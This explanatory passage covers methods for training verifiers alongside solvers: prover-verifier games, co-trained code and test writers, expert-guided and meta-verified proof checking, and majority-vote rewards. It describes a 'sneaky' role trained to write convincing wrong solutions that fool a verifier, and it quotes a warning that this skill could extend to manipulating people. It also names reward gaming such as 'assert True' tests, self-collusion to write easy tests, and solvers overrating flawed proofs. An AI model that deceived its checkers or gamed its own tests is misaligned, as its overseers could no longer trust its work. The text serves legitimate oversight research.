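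R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

The 1 − c in the second term makes wrong answers the goal of the sneaky role. The reward r must be higher for a solution that fits its role than for any solution that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must be higher for more convincing ones.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that, when the verifier leads, the game is at equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Completeness means that the helpful solver always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts its answers, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong answer. The theorem assumes that the solver can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions and that it always finds its best response. The proof also takes for granted that an error-free verifier exists.

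Real language models meet none of these conditions. They sample their solutions at random and can represent only some of the possible functions. Training finds an approximate, local equilibrium at best, and a small verifier will always make some errors. The theorem is a reason to set up the game this way, but it guarantees nothing about the trained models.

In practice, Kirchner and colleagues expanded GSM8K with 100,000 synthetic problems, gave half of the problems to each model, and trained in rounds:

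1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixes solutions from the initial solver and from the solvers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones.
2. The solver trains against this fixed verifier in both roles, using reinforcement learning.
3. The new solutions go into the next verifier's training data.

Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. A trick that fooled one verifier becomes a training example for the next.

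The reward that worked best starts by subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score. Any solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution above the average gets its adjusted score if it fits its role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. Here is how this would work for four of the solutions to the problem of Beth's cookies, with invented verifier scores that average 0.5.

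| Solution | Final answer | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full derivation | 6 (right) | 2 | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| B: takes a dozen as 10 | 5 (wrong) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C: 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 (right) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| E: 16 ÷ 8 = 2 | 2 (wrong) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, solution C loses more than solution B, although C has the right answer and B doesn't. Tango's verifier could only weaken the push towards "4 + 2 = 6", but this verifier can reverse it if it rates the solution as unconvincing.

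The reward breaks the theorem's first condition, since C fits the helpful role and B doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the verifier's score to solutions that fit their role and −2 to all others. It worked less well, and the two roles soon developed distinct styles, so a verifier could tell which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had worried about a similar "tell". With the reward Kirchner and colleagues preferred, a very small classifier could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing throughout the last.

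### How strong the verifier has to be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's size by its pretraining compute, as a fraction of the solver's. Training went similarly for verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the solver's size.

When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the solver's size, training was unstable and the solver became weak and hard to read. Asked for the age of a girl's father, it wrote many lines about defining "useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the solver, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the solver got many answers right but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They acknowledge that better training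 settings might have fixed either problem.

To test the verifiers, the team trained new solvers in the sneaky role alone. An attack usually counted as successful when 95% of the solver's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier was a hundredth of the solver's size, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. The attacks used rewards much like those in training, and Kirchner and colleagues call them far from complete, so a different kind of attack might still succeed.

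The wrong solutions that did get past the verifier became subtler. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution sets everything up properly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates need four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. A reader who follows the argument without redoing the division will miss the error.

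A model that can write solutions that fool the verifier is a hazard in itself. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that solver-verifier games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill could extend to manipulating people. In Kirchner and colleagues' set-up, the helpful and sneaky solvers are the same model with different prompts.

### What people could judge in 45 seconds

The game was meant to make solutions legible, meaning easy for a person to check. Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions. The team collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

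Training a solver only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. They grew longer, worked through the problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. People judging these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's project summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

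Solutions from the helpful role became easier and quicker to judge as the rounds went on. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as those of the initial solver, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game therefore preserved the solver's original legibility while increasing the share of answers it got right. Contractors were told to guess if they ran out of time, so the study measured how well people can judge a solution quickly. It doesn't show how well they would do with ten minutes to work through it on paper.

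The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute for each solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the decline more easily than learning, since practice should have raised accuracy. The human results for the verifier as large as the solver come from the same pilot.

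### The legibility tax

The solver from the game was less accurate than one trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness alone in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

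Newer models show a similar but looser pattern. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weak models the opening parts of solutions by 12 reasoning models and measured how often they could then reach the right answer. The more accurate reasoning models tended to be less useful to the weak ones, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, came first, so accuracy doesn't have to cost legibility. (This study didn't involve human readers either.)

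One possible cause of the tax is that the solver has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier uses to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve the problem and a second to turn the working into a legible justification. Kim and Lee built such a system. They train a solver only for correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that is easy to check.

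The translator has a faithful role, in which it must keep the solver's answer, and a sneaky role, in which it must argue convincingly for a wrong one. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer so it knows what to avoid. Kim and Lee proved a matching theorem, in which an equilibrium corresponds to a faithful translator together with completeness and soundness. Their version of completeness requires only that the verifier accept the right answers the translator gives, not that every answer be right.

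On Kim and Lee's figures, the tax has almost disappeared. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with its translator, a difference of about one problem. Their own version of the older game got only 22.3% right.

This result is less informative than it looks, because the faithful translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells the model to end with it, so accuracy could hardly have fallen. Kim and Lee didn't run a human study on the harder question of whether the translations are easy to check, but they do give examples. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. By round 8, the faithful translation calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without adding 42 and 126. It is shorter than the earlier translations, but it leaves out a step that a reader needs.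 The sneaky translation from the same round also skips the addition and answers 126.

The comparison with the older game is uncertain too. Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023 that solved 9.6% of the problems before training, with Qwen2 1.5B as the verifier. They changed the training algorithm and the verifier's loss function, and stopped the older game after four rounds because the sneaky solver could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They note that their version did not let the solver reason before writing its proof, which may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. A stronger model that could reason first might lose much less accuracy.

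### The answer key still decides

In all the experiments on mathematics problems by Kirchner and colleagues and by Kim and Lee, a rule labels each solution by using SymPy to compare its final answer with the answer key. Hammond and Adam-Day label programs by running tests. The games make a verifier harder to fool about whether a solution passes the rule-based check but, as in Tango, don't change what counts as correct.

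A solution like "4 + 2 = 6" therefore counts as correct, and the sneaky role gets no reward for it. The verifier may still give it a low score because it resembles wrong solutions, as in the table above, but the game doesn't train the verifier to recognise that the argument is bad. Errors in the rule can harm the verifier's training more directly. If the program failed to recognise "six" as 6, the sneaky solver could write a perfect derivation, end it with "six" and get the full reward. The next verifier would then learn to reject a correct solution.

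*SPC* (2025) applies the game to individual reasoning steps. One model turns a correct step into an incorrect one and earns +1 if a critic fails to notice, while the critic gets −1. The altered step counts only if it makes language models less likely to solve the problem. This trains the critic to check the reasoning, but it excludes false steps that don't lower the success rate.

A solver and a judge can also be trained against each other without a rule-based check. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), the judge learns from reference answers alongside the solver, and no program labels the solver's outputs. On four-digit multiplication, a 14-billion-parameter judge brought the solver close to the results of training with a rule-based reward. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the solver surpassed those results by step 4,000. The judge tended to give wrong answers more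 reward the closer they were to the right one, which a pass-or-fail reward can't do.

For some tasks, a person can write a verifier and prove that it is sound, so it needs no training. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model that can satisfy such a verifier "self-proving". Its example is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A verifier can confirm that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 by checking that 6 divides both and that 18 − 12 = 6, because every common divisor must also divide the difference. A small model trained only to give answers got 99.8% right but proved none of them. Training on examples of accepted proofs let it prove its answer 60.3% of the time, and adding intermediate steps to those examples raised this to 96.7%. Because the verifier is sound, a user can trust an individual answer that passes,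 however unreliable the model is in general. But someone has to devise a sound check for each task, and nobody has one for whether an argument in ordinary language is valid.

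## How can a model that writes tests be trained alongside a model that writes code?

Programs are easier to check than arguments in ordinary language because a computer can run them. A learned verifier for code can therefore write tests for a computer to run, instead of reading a program and judging whether it is correct. Each test consists of an input and the output a correct program should give, so the verifier uses its own judgement only to choose the inputs and predict the outputs.

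Writing a test is often much easier than solving the problem, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. One of their problems asks for a program that splits a list of numbers into three consecutive parts so that the sum of the parts' first elements is as small as possible. The program has to handle any list, but a test writer can pick a short one and work out the answer by hand. Their trained model picked [2, 3, 4, 1], compared the three possible splits, and correctly gave 6 as the expected output.

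A test is wrong if its expected output is wrong, which makes correct programs fail it, and weak if wrong programs can pass it. The test above is right but fairly weak, because a program that adds up the three smallest numbers also returns 6. That program would fail on the list [5, 1, 2, 3]. The first part always starts with 5, so the right answer is 8, but the three smallest numbers add up to 6.

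Without further training, models write many wrong tests. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Solve and Verify*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The model solved 38.6% of the problems, but the reference solution passed only 18.6% of its test sets. Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting raised the pass rate for test sets to 31.4%. Even so, using these better tests to choose among several programs lowered the share of problems solved from 38.6% to 35.0%.

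### Keeping the programs and tests that agree

Lin and colleagues' method, Sol-Ver, trains one model to write both programs and tests, without reference solutions or trusted tests. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for each problem. The problems are also its own work, 103,280 of them, inspired by snippets of open-source code.
2. It writes test inputs and predicts the output for each input several times. The most common prediction becomes the expected output.
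3. A computer runs the programs on the tests. If at least one program passes every test, Sol-Ver treats that program and the tests as correct.
4. The model learns to imitate these programs and tests. It then learns from pairs, in which it should prefer a passing program to a failing one, and the accepted output to a different prediction for the same input.

After three rounds of Sol-Ver training, the model solved 41.0% of MBPP problems, up from 38.6%, and 27.2% of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 18.2%. The expected outputs it predicted for its tests improved more, from 42.7% to 51.8% correct on MBPP and from 20.1% to 41.5% on LiveCodeBench. The tests became only slightly better at catching flawed programs. The share of such programs that passed fell from 12.8% to 9.6% on MBPP and from 20.8% to 18.6% on LiveCodeBench. The published abstract of *Learning to Solve and Verify* reports a 17.49%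 relative gain in test accuracy, but that figure matches the average relative fall in the share of flawed programs that passed.

Agreement between a program and a test is some evidence for both, because careless mistakes in the two are unlikely to match. It can't rule out a mistake that both share. One of Sol-Ver's problems asks for the number of whole minutes in a given number of seconds. In the first round, the model wrote a test expecting 3 minutes for 3,781 seconds, when the answer is 63. The number 3 would be right for a different question, the minutes past the hour. A program based on the same misreading would pass the test, and Sol-Ver would train on both. (By the third round, the model expected 63.)

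Agreement also means little if the tests are weak. If every test expects the output "True", a program that always returns "True" passes them all. Sol-Ver therefore selects tests with varied outputs and tests that exercise different branches of the program.

A failed test is harder to interpret, since either the program or the test could be wrong. In the first round, Sol-Ver found a program that passed all of its tests for only 45% of problems, and it discarded the rest. Accepting programs that passed only some of their tests doubled the number of training pairs, but the model then solved 36.0% of MBPP problems instead of 40.8%.

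### A reward for tests that tell programs apart

CURE, a method from Wang, Yang and colleagues, uses training problems that come with trusted tests but no reference solution. For each problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests, and a computer runs every program on every test. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

The reward for a new test depends on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones. CURE derives it from three probabilities:

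- **p_u** is the probability that a new test is correct.
- **p_01** is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- **p_00** is the probability that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

The first digit describes the program and the second the test, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The derivation assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one.

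Suppose we run a correct program and a wrong program on the same new test. Let X be +1 if only the correct program passes, −1 if only the wrong one passes, and 0 if they get the same result.

- If the test is correct, which has probability p_u, the correct program passes. X is +1 if the wrong program fails, with probability 1 − p_01, and 0 otherwise.
- If the test is incorrect, which has probability 1 − p_u, the correct program fails. X is −1 if the wrong program passes, with probability p_00, and 0 otherwise.

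The average of X is therefore

μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

Over m tests, the correct program passes an average of mμ more than the wrong one. If μ is positive and the tests are independent, the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one with probability at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8), which approaches 1 as m grows. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to outscore the correct one.

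The table compares two invented test writers. The first often makes mistakes but tries hard inputs. The second uses only inputs that almost any program handles, such as the list [1, 1, 1] in the splitting problem.

| Test writer | p_u | p_01 | p_00 | μ | Average lead over 16 tests | Chance the correct program wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 5.1 | 98% |
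| Trivial | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 51% |

The second writer's tests are nearly always right, but they often give the two programs the same score. If tests were rewarded whenever correct programs passed them, the reward would depend only on p_u, and training would favor this writer.

CURE estimates μ for each test from the results of the 16 programs. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Suppose 6 programs are correct and 10 are wrong. If all 6 correct programs pass a test and 7 of the wrong ones fail it, the reward is +7. If all 16 programs pass, the reward is 0. If a correct program fails and 2 wrong ones pass, the reward is −2.

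The team also trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the simpler reward, which is 1 if all correct programs pass the test and 0 otherwise. Wrong programs then passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%.

CURE trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the accuracy of their tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the share of problems they solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points. When 16 tests were used to choose among 16 programs, the share solved rose by 9.0 points. A smaller model trained with CURE then wrote all the tests for training another model to code, and the results were about as good as with trusted tests. A trained test writer may therefore be able to replace trusted tests on new problems.

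### When the test writer can see the code

CURE's test writer sees only the problem, so it can't aim a test at a bug in a particular program. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, let the test writer read the program but warn that a model playing both roles could write easy tests for its own programs, a failure they call self-collusion.

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Let P be the share of tests that a program passes, and V the share of tests that are valid. Suppose the coding role earns P, and the testing role earns an equal mix of V and 1 − P, so that it gains when programs fail. The total is

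P + ½V + ½(1 − P) = ½ + ½V + ½P

The total reward is highest when the tests are valid and the program passes all of them. A model that maximised this total would therefore write easy tests, even though its testing role gains from hard ones.

Code-A1 avoids self-collusion by training two separate models, a code writer rewarded when its programs pass the tests and a test writer rewarded when they fail. The Code-A1 paper doesn't measure how serious self-collusion is, because the only single-model system it trains isn't shown its own programs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports that UTRL, another adversarial method, also trains separate models to write code and tests, and that it uses reference programs during training.

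*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to remove the incentive to write easy tests. A single model writes both programs and tests, and it can read the programs it tests. Training rewards the programs only for passing tests from the dataset, so the model can't earn more for them by writing easy tests. For the tests, training first rewards any that the reference solution passes. Once the model writes these reliably, training rewards only tests that the reference solution passes and a given wrong program fails. A small model that started with the second reward would earn almost no reward for a long time.

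### How Code-A1 trains its two models

For each problem, Code-A1's solver writes eight programs, and the test writer writes eight sets of five tests for each program. Code-A1 then runs every test on a reference solution. A test is valid if it runs without error, doesn't repeat another test in its set, and its predicted output matches the reference solution's. If only the predicted output is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference solution's output and still uses the test to judge the program, but the test writer gets no credit for that test's validity.

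For each problem, Code-A1 also keeps a store of tests that earlier programs failed, called the Mistake Book. Each test has a count that goes up with each later failure and down with each pass, and Code-A1 removes the test when its count reaches zero. The solver's reward is the average of its pass rates on stored and new tests, so it can't do well by fixing one bug and bringing back an old one.

The test writer's reward is

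R = α × V + (1 − α) × ½(P_old − P_new + 1)

where P_old and P_new are the program's pass rates on stored and new tests. The second term is higher when the new tests are harder than the stored ones. Suppose a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid. The solver earns 0.6. With α at 0.5, the test writer earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

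The weight α balances the validity of tests against their difficulty. When α was 1, only validity counted, and the test writer converged on trivial tests. When α was 0, only difficulty counted, and training became unstable. The team used 0.5, which gave the best results for both models.

In one problem, the solver had to write a program that finds every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target, without duplicates. Its program passed all eight of the dataset's tests but returned duplicates when numbers in the list repeated. After training, the test writer produced inputs that exposed the bug, such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0.

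### What the two models gained

Wang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on 9,688 difficult problems from the KodCode dataset. They compared Code-A1 with training on KodCode's own tests and with self-play, in which one model wrote both programs and tests but saw only the problem when writing tests. The paper describes KodCode's tests as human-annotated, although KodCode was released as a synthetic dataset. The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks.

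| Model size | Before training | Dataset's tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| 3B | 60.8% | 65.1% | 64.7% | 66.2% |
| 7B | 68.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but its lead over using the dataset's tests was about one point or less. The 1.5B model's average fell to 55.0% when the test writer saw only the problem and not the program, and to 55.8% when the Mistake Book was removed instead.

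The test-writing score is a validity score multiplied by the share of planted bugs that the valid tests caught. The trained 3B model scored 15.29, beating the untrained 7B model's 14.72. Its lead came from writing valid tests more often, since those tests caught a slightly smaller share of the planted bugs. The result is only weak evidence for using two models, because the 3B self-play model scored 15.09.

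The team also had the trained 1.5B test writer produce a fixed set of tests and trained a new solver on them. That solver averaged 56.8%, almost the same as the 57.0% from training the two models together. The solver therefore seems to benefit mostly from better tests, and little from training against a test writer that keeps adapting.

### What the tests rest on

These methods differ in what they need from outside.

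| Method | Reference solutions | Trusted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sol-Ver | No | No |
| CURE | No | Yes |
| Code-A1 | Yes | Not for its rewards |
| Xu and colleagues' two-stage method | Yes | Yes |

Liang and colleagues note that CURE trains without reference code but still relies on reference supervision, because its trusted tests act as an answer key.

In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do without either kind of reference. One model writes both programs and tests, and a selection rule picks the programs that are likely to be correct, based on the pattern of passes and failures. The selected programs earn a reward, and so do the tests they pass. The model could collect the test reward by writing "assert True", a test that every program passes. Fan and colleagues therefore make small changes to a selected program and give an extra reward to tests that detect the changes.

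On a 7B coding model, this method raised the average coding score from 34.7% to as much as 39.8% without labelled problems. With ten labelled problems, used mainly to keep adjusting the selection rule, the score reached 42.2%. This is close to the 43.2% from training with reference solutions and tests throughout. With the ten labelled problems but without the extra reward for detecting changes, the score was 35.3%.

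The labelled problems helped because a fixed selection rule can become less accurate as the model changes. The team discovered this by running the selected programs on official tests, which a developer without trusted tests couldn't do. Running two programs can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) also rewards programs by comparing their outputs on shared inputs, without trusted outputs to check against.

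Trusted tests also have gaps, and CURE's reward can reinforce them. The program that returned duplicate triplets passed all eight of its dataset's tests, so CURE would count it as correct. If the test writer then produced [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], CURE would treat that test as wrong because the program fails it. The test could not receive a positive reward, even though it exposes a real bug.

A reference solution would settle that case, but it can add requirements that aren't in the problem. One of Code-A1's tests for the triplet problem expects [−2, 0, 2] followed by [−2, 1, 1], the order in which the reference solution returns them. The problem doesn't specify an order, so a correct program that returned them the other way round would fail the test.

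## How can a verifier be trained when there is no answer to match?

Proof checkers such as Lean can verify formal proofs, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, which these programs can't check. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare with an answer key. A verifier for such proofs has to learn what counts as correct from another source, such as expert judgements, reference solutions or the solver's most common answers.

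### Learning from experts' scores

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues began with human experts. They collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs on three levels:

- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
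- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a serious gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors it finds and predicts the score. If the experts gave the proof s and the verifier predicts s′, the verifier's reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Predicting 1 for a proof that the experts scored 0.5 earns 0.5, and predicting 1 for a proof they scored 0 earns nothing.

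This reward doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons for its score. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. A verifier that overlooks the missing case, objects to a correct calculation and predicts 0.5 still earns the full reward. Tango's verifier had a similar weakness, but it does more harm here because the solver later uses the verifier's analyses to revise its proofs.

### Checking the errors that the verifier reports

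Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, which judges whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their ratings. It gives an analysis 0 if all the reported errors are invented and 0.5 if only some of them are. It gives 1 if the analysis reports no invented errors, describes the proof accurately and draws the right score from what it found. The verifier's reward then becomes

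R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_score is the closeness term 1 − |s′ − s| and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. The table applies this to the proof that skips a case, assuming the layout is right.

| What the verifier reports | Predicted score | Reward before | R_meta | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The missing case and an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
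| Only an invented error | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No errors | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which are to accept an analysis that reports no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore penalises false alarms, and only the experts' score penalises missed errors.

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out data rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier measured this quality, and the verifier had been trained to score well on its checks, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement. The increase also doesn't mean that the verifier missed fewer errors, since the meta-verifier doesn't count missed errors.

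### Rewarding the solver for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked a solver to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They made honest self-assessment part of the solver's reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the closeness of the solver's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification rating of the solver's self-assessment.

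If the verifier scores a proof 0, the solver receives a reward of 0.24 for also scoring it 0 and identifying the real errors, but nothing for scoring it 1. If the verifier scores the proof 0.5, the solver receives 0.62 for an accurate self-assessment and 0.50 for scoring it 1. A proof that the verifier scores 1 earns at least 0.76, so the solver always receives more for writing a good proof than for admitting that its proof is bad.

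This formula uses no expert or answer key. If a proof contains an error that the verifier misses, the solver gets the full reward by rating the proof perfect. The verifier therefore has to keep improving as the solver's errors become subtler, which requires newly labelled proofs for training.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

Expert marking became slower as the problems got harder. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced it entirely with an automatic procedure:

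1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports errors, the system collects m meta-verification judgements. The analysis is valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis found a valid error, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

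Imagine a proof that x⁵ − x is divisible by 30 for every whole number x. It factors the expression into (x − 1) × x × (x + 1) × (x² + 1) and uses the fact that three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 2 and a multiple of 3. It then shows that one of the three is a multiple of 5 if x ends in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9, and concludes that the result holds for every x. The proof omits numbers ending in 2, 3, 7 or 8, for which x² + 1 is the multiple of 5.

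Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2 (invented values). Five analyses find nothing wrong and score the proof 1. Two point out the missing case and score it 0.5. The eighth also scores it 0.5, but because it claims the factorisation is wrong. Each of the three critical analyses gets five meta-verification judgements. All five confirm one report of the missing case, four confirm the other, and only one confirms the complaint about the factorisation. Two valid analyses gave the lowest score, so the proof gets 0.5, even though five of the eight analyses accepted it.

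If only one analysis had identified the missing case, the system would have discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. If none had, the system would have scored the proof 1, and the next verifier would have learned to accept the gap. More analyses make this less likely. If each has an independent 20% chance of finding the gap, all eight miss it 17% of the time, and all 64 miss it less than once in a million. But if the model doesn't classify this kind of gap as an error, 64 analyses are no better than one. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in their quality checks.

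### Who graded the competition results

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the highest-scoring proof for each competition problem. The system's own verifier graded some of the other tests.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
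| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Experts |
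| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad | Scores rose with more rounds of revision | Its own verifier |

The expert-graded results are strong evidence that the method works. Every fully solved competition problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's solver had been trained to satisfy a verifier from the same series and the other two models had not.

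### Replacing experts with reference solutions

A model that can't find an error on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use this comparison to train a verifier without expert scores. They give the reference solution to one copy of the model, the teacher, but not to another, the student. The student writes feedback on the solver's attempts, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also earns a reward when its verdict matches the answer key.

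The method therefore still needs worked solutions for the feedback and final answers for the verdicts during training. It needs neither when the verifier is in use.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the verifier on hard mathematics problems, letting an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver revise its work for up to 20 rounds. On problems the solver normally got right less than a fifth of the time, it scored 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 earlier attempts, it scored 5.5%, about double its score with the untrained verifier. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped only a little. Meta-verification by GPT-5.2 also had little effect, but GPT-5.2 wasn't specially trained on experts' ratings, so this isn't a direct test of DeepSeek's version.

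Better written feedback contributed to the gain, along with better verdicts. When the team supplied correct verdicts from the answer key, adding an untrained verifier's written feedback raised accuracy on the easier of the two problem sets by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2.

Wu and Raghunathan then took a solver that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve and trained it with the verifier's feedback available during its attempts. Its accuracy over both problem sets, measured without a verifier, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. A solver that wrote its own feedback, with no reference solutions involved, reached 29.8%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on reference solutions, though the solver's reward still came from the answer key in both cases.

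### Using the majority answer as the key

When there are no experts, reference solutions or answer keys, the solver's most common answer can stand in for the key. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and rewarded answers that matched the most frequent one. They trained on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

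The method treats agreement as a sign of correctness, which goes wrong when the solver repeats a mistake. Suppose five solutions to the problem of Beth's cookies give 5, 5, 5, 6 and 2, because three of them count a dozen as ten. The majority answer, 5, becomes the answer key. Under GRPO, the three solutions that give 5 each get an advantage of +0.82, and the correct solution, which gives 6, gets −1.22.

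Even a wrong key produces some correct rewards. The solution that answers 2 is wrong and correctly gets 0. When wrong answers are scattered, many of the rewards can be correct. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which uses majority votes to guide a model without changing its weights, reports that only 16.56% of its majority answers on the 2024 AIME were correct, but 71.71% of the resulting rewards were.

Training erodes this protection because it rewards agreement. Suppose a wrong answer gets 3 votes out of 10, the correct answer gets 1, and the other six votes are scattered among other wrong answers. Those six answers rightly go unrewarded, so 6 of the 10 rewards are correct. If the leading wrong answer later gets 9 votes and the correct one gets 1, no rewards are correct. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained a small Qwen3 model with TTRL, the share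 of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct majority answers stayed at around 70%.

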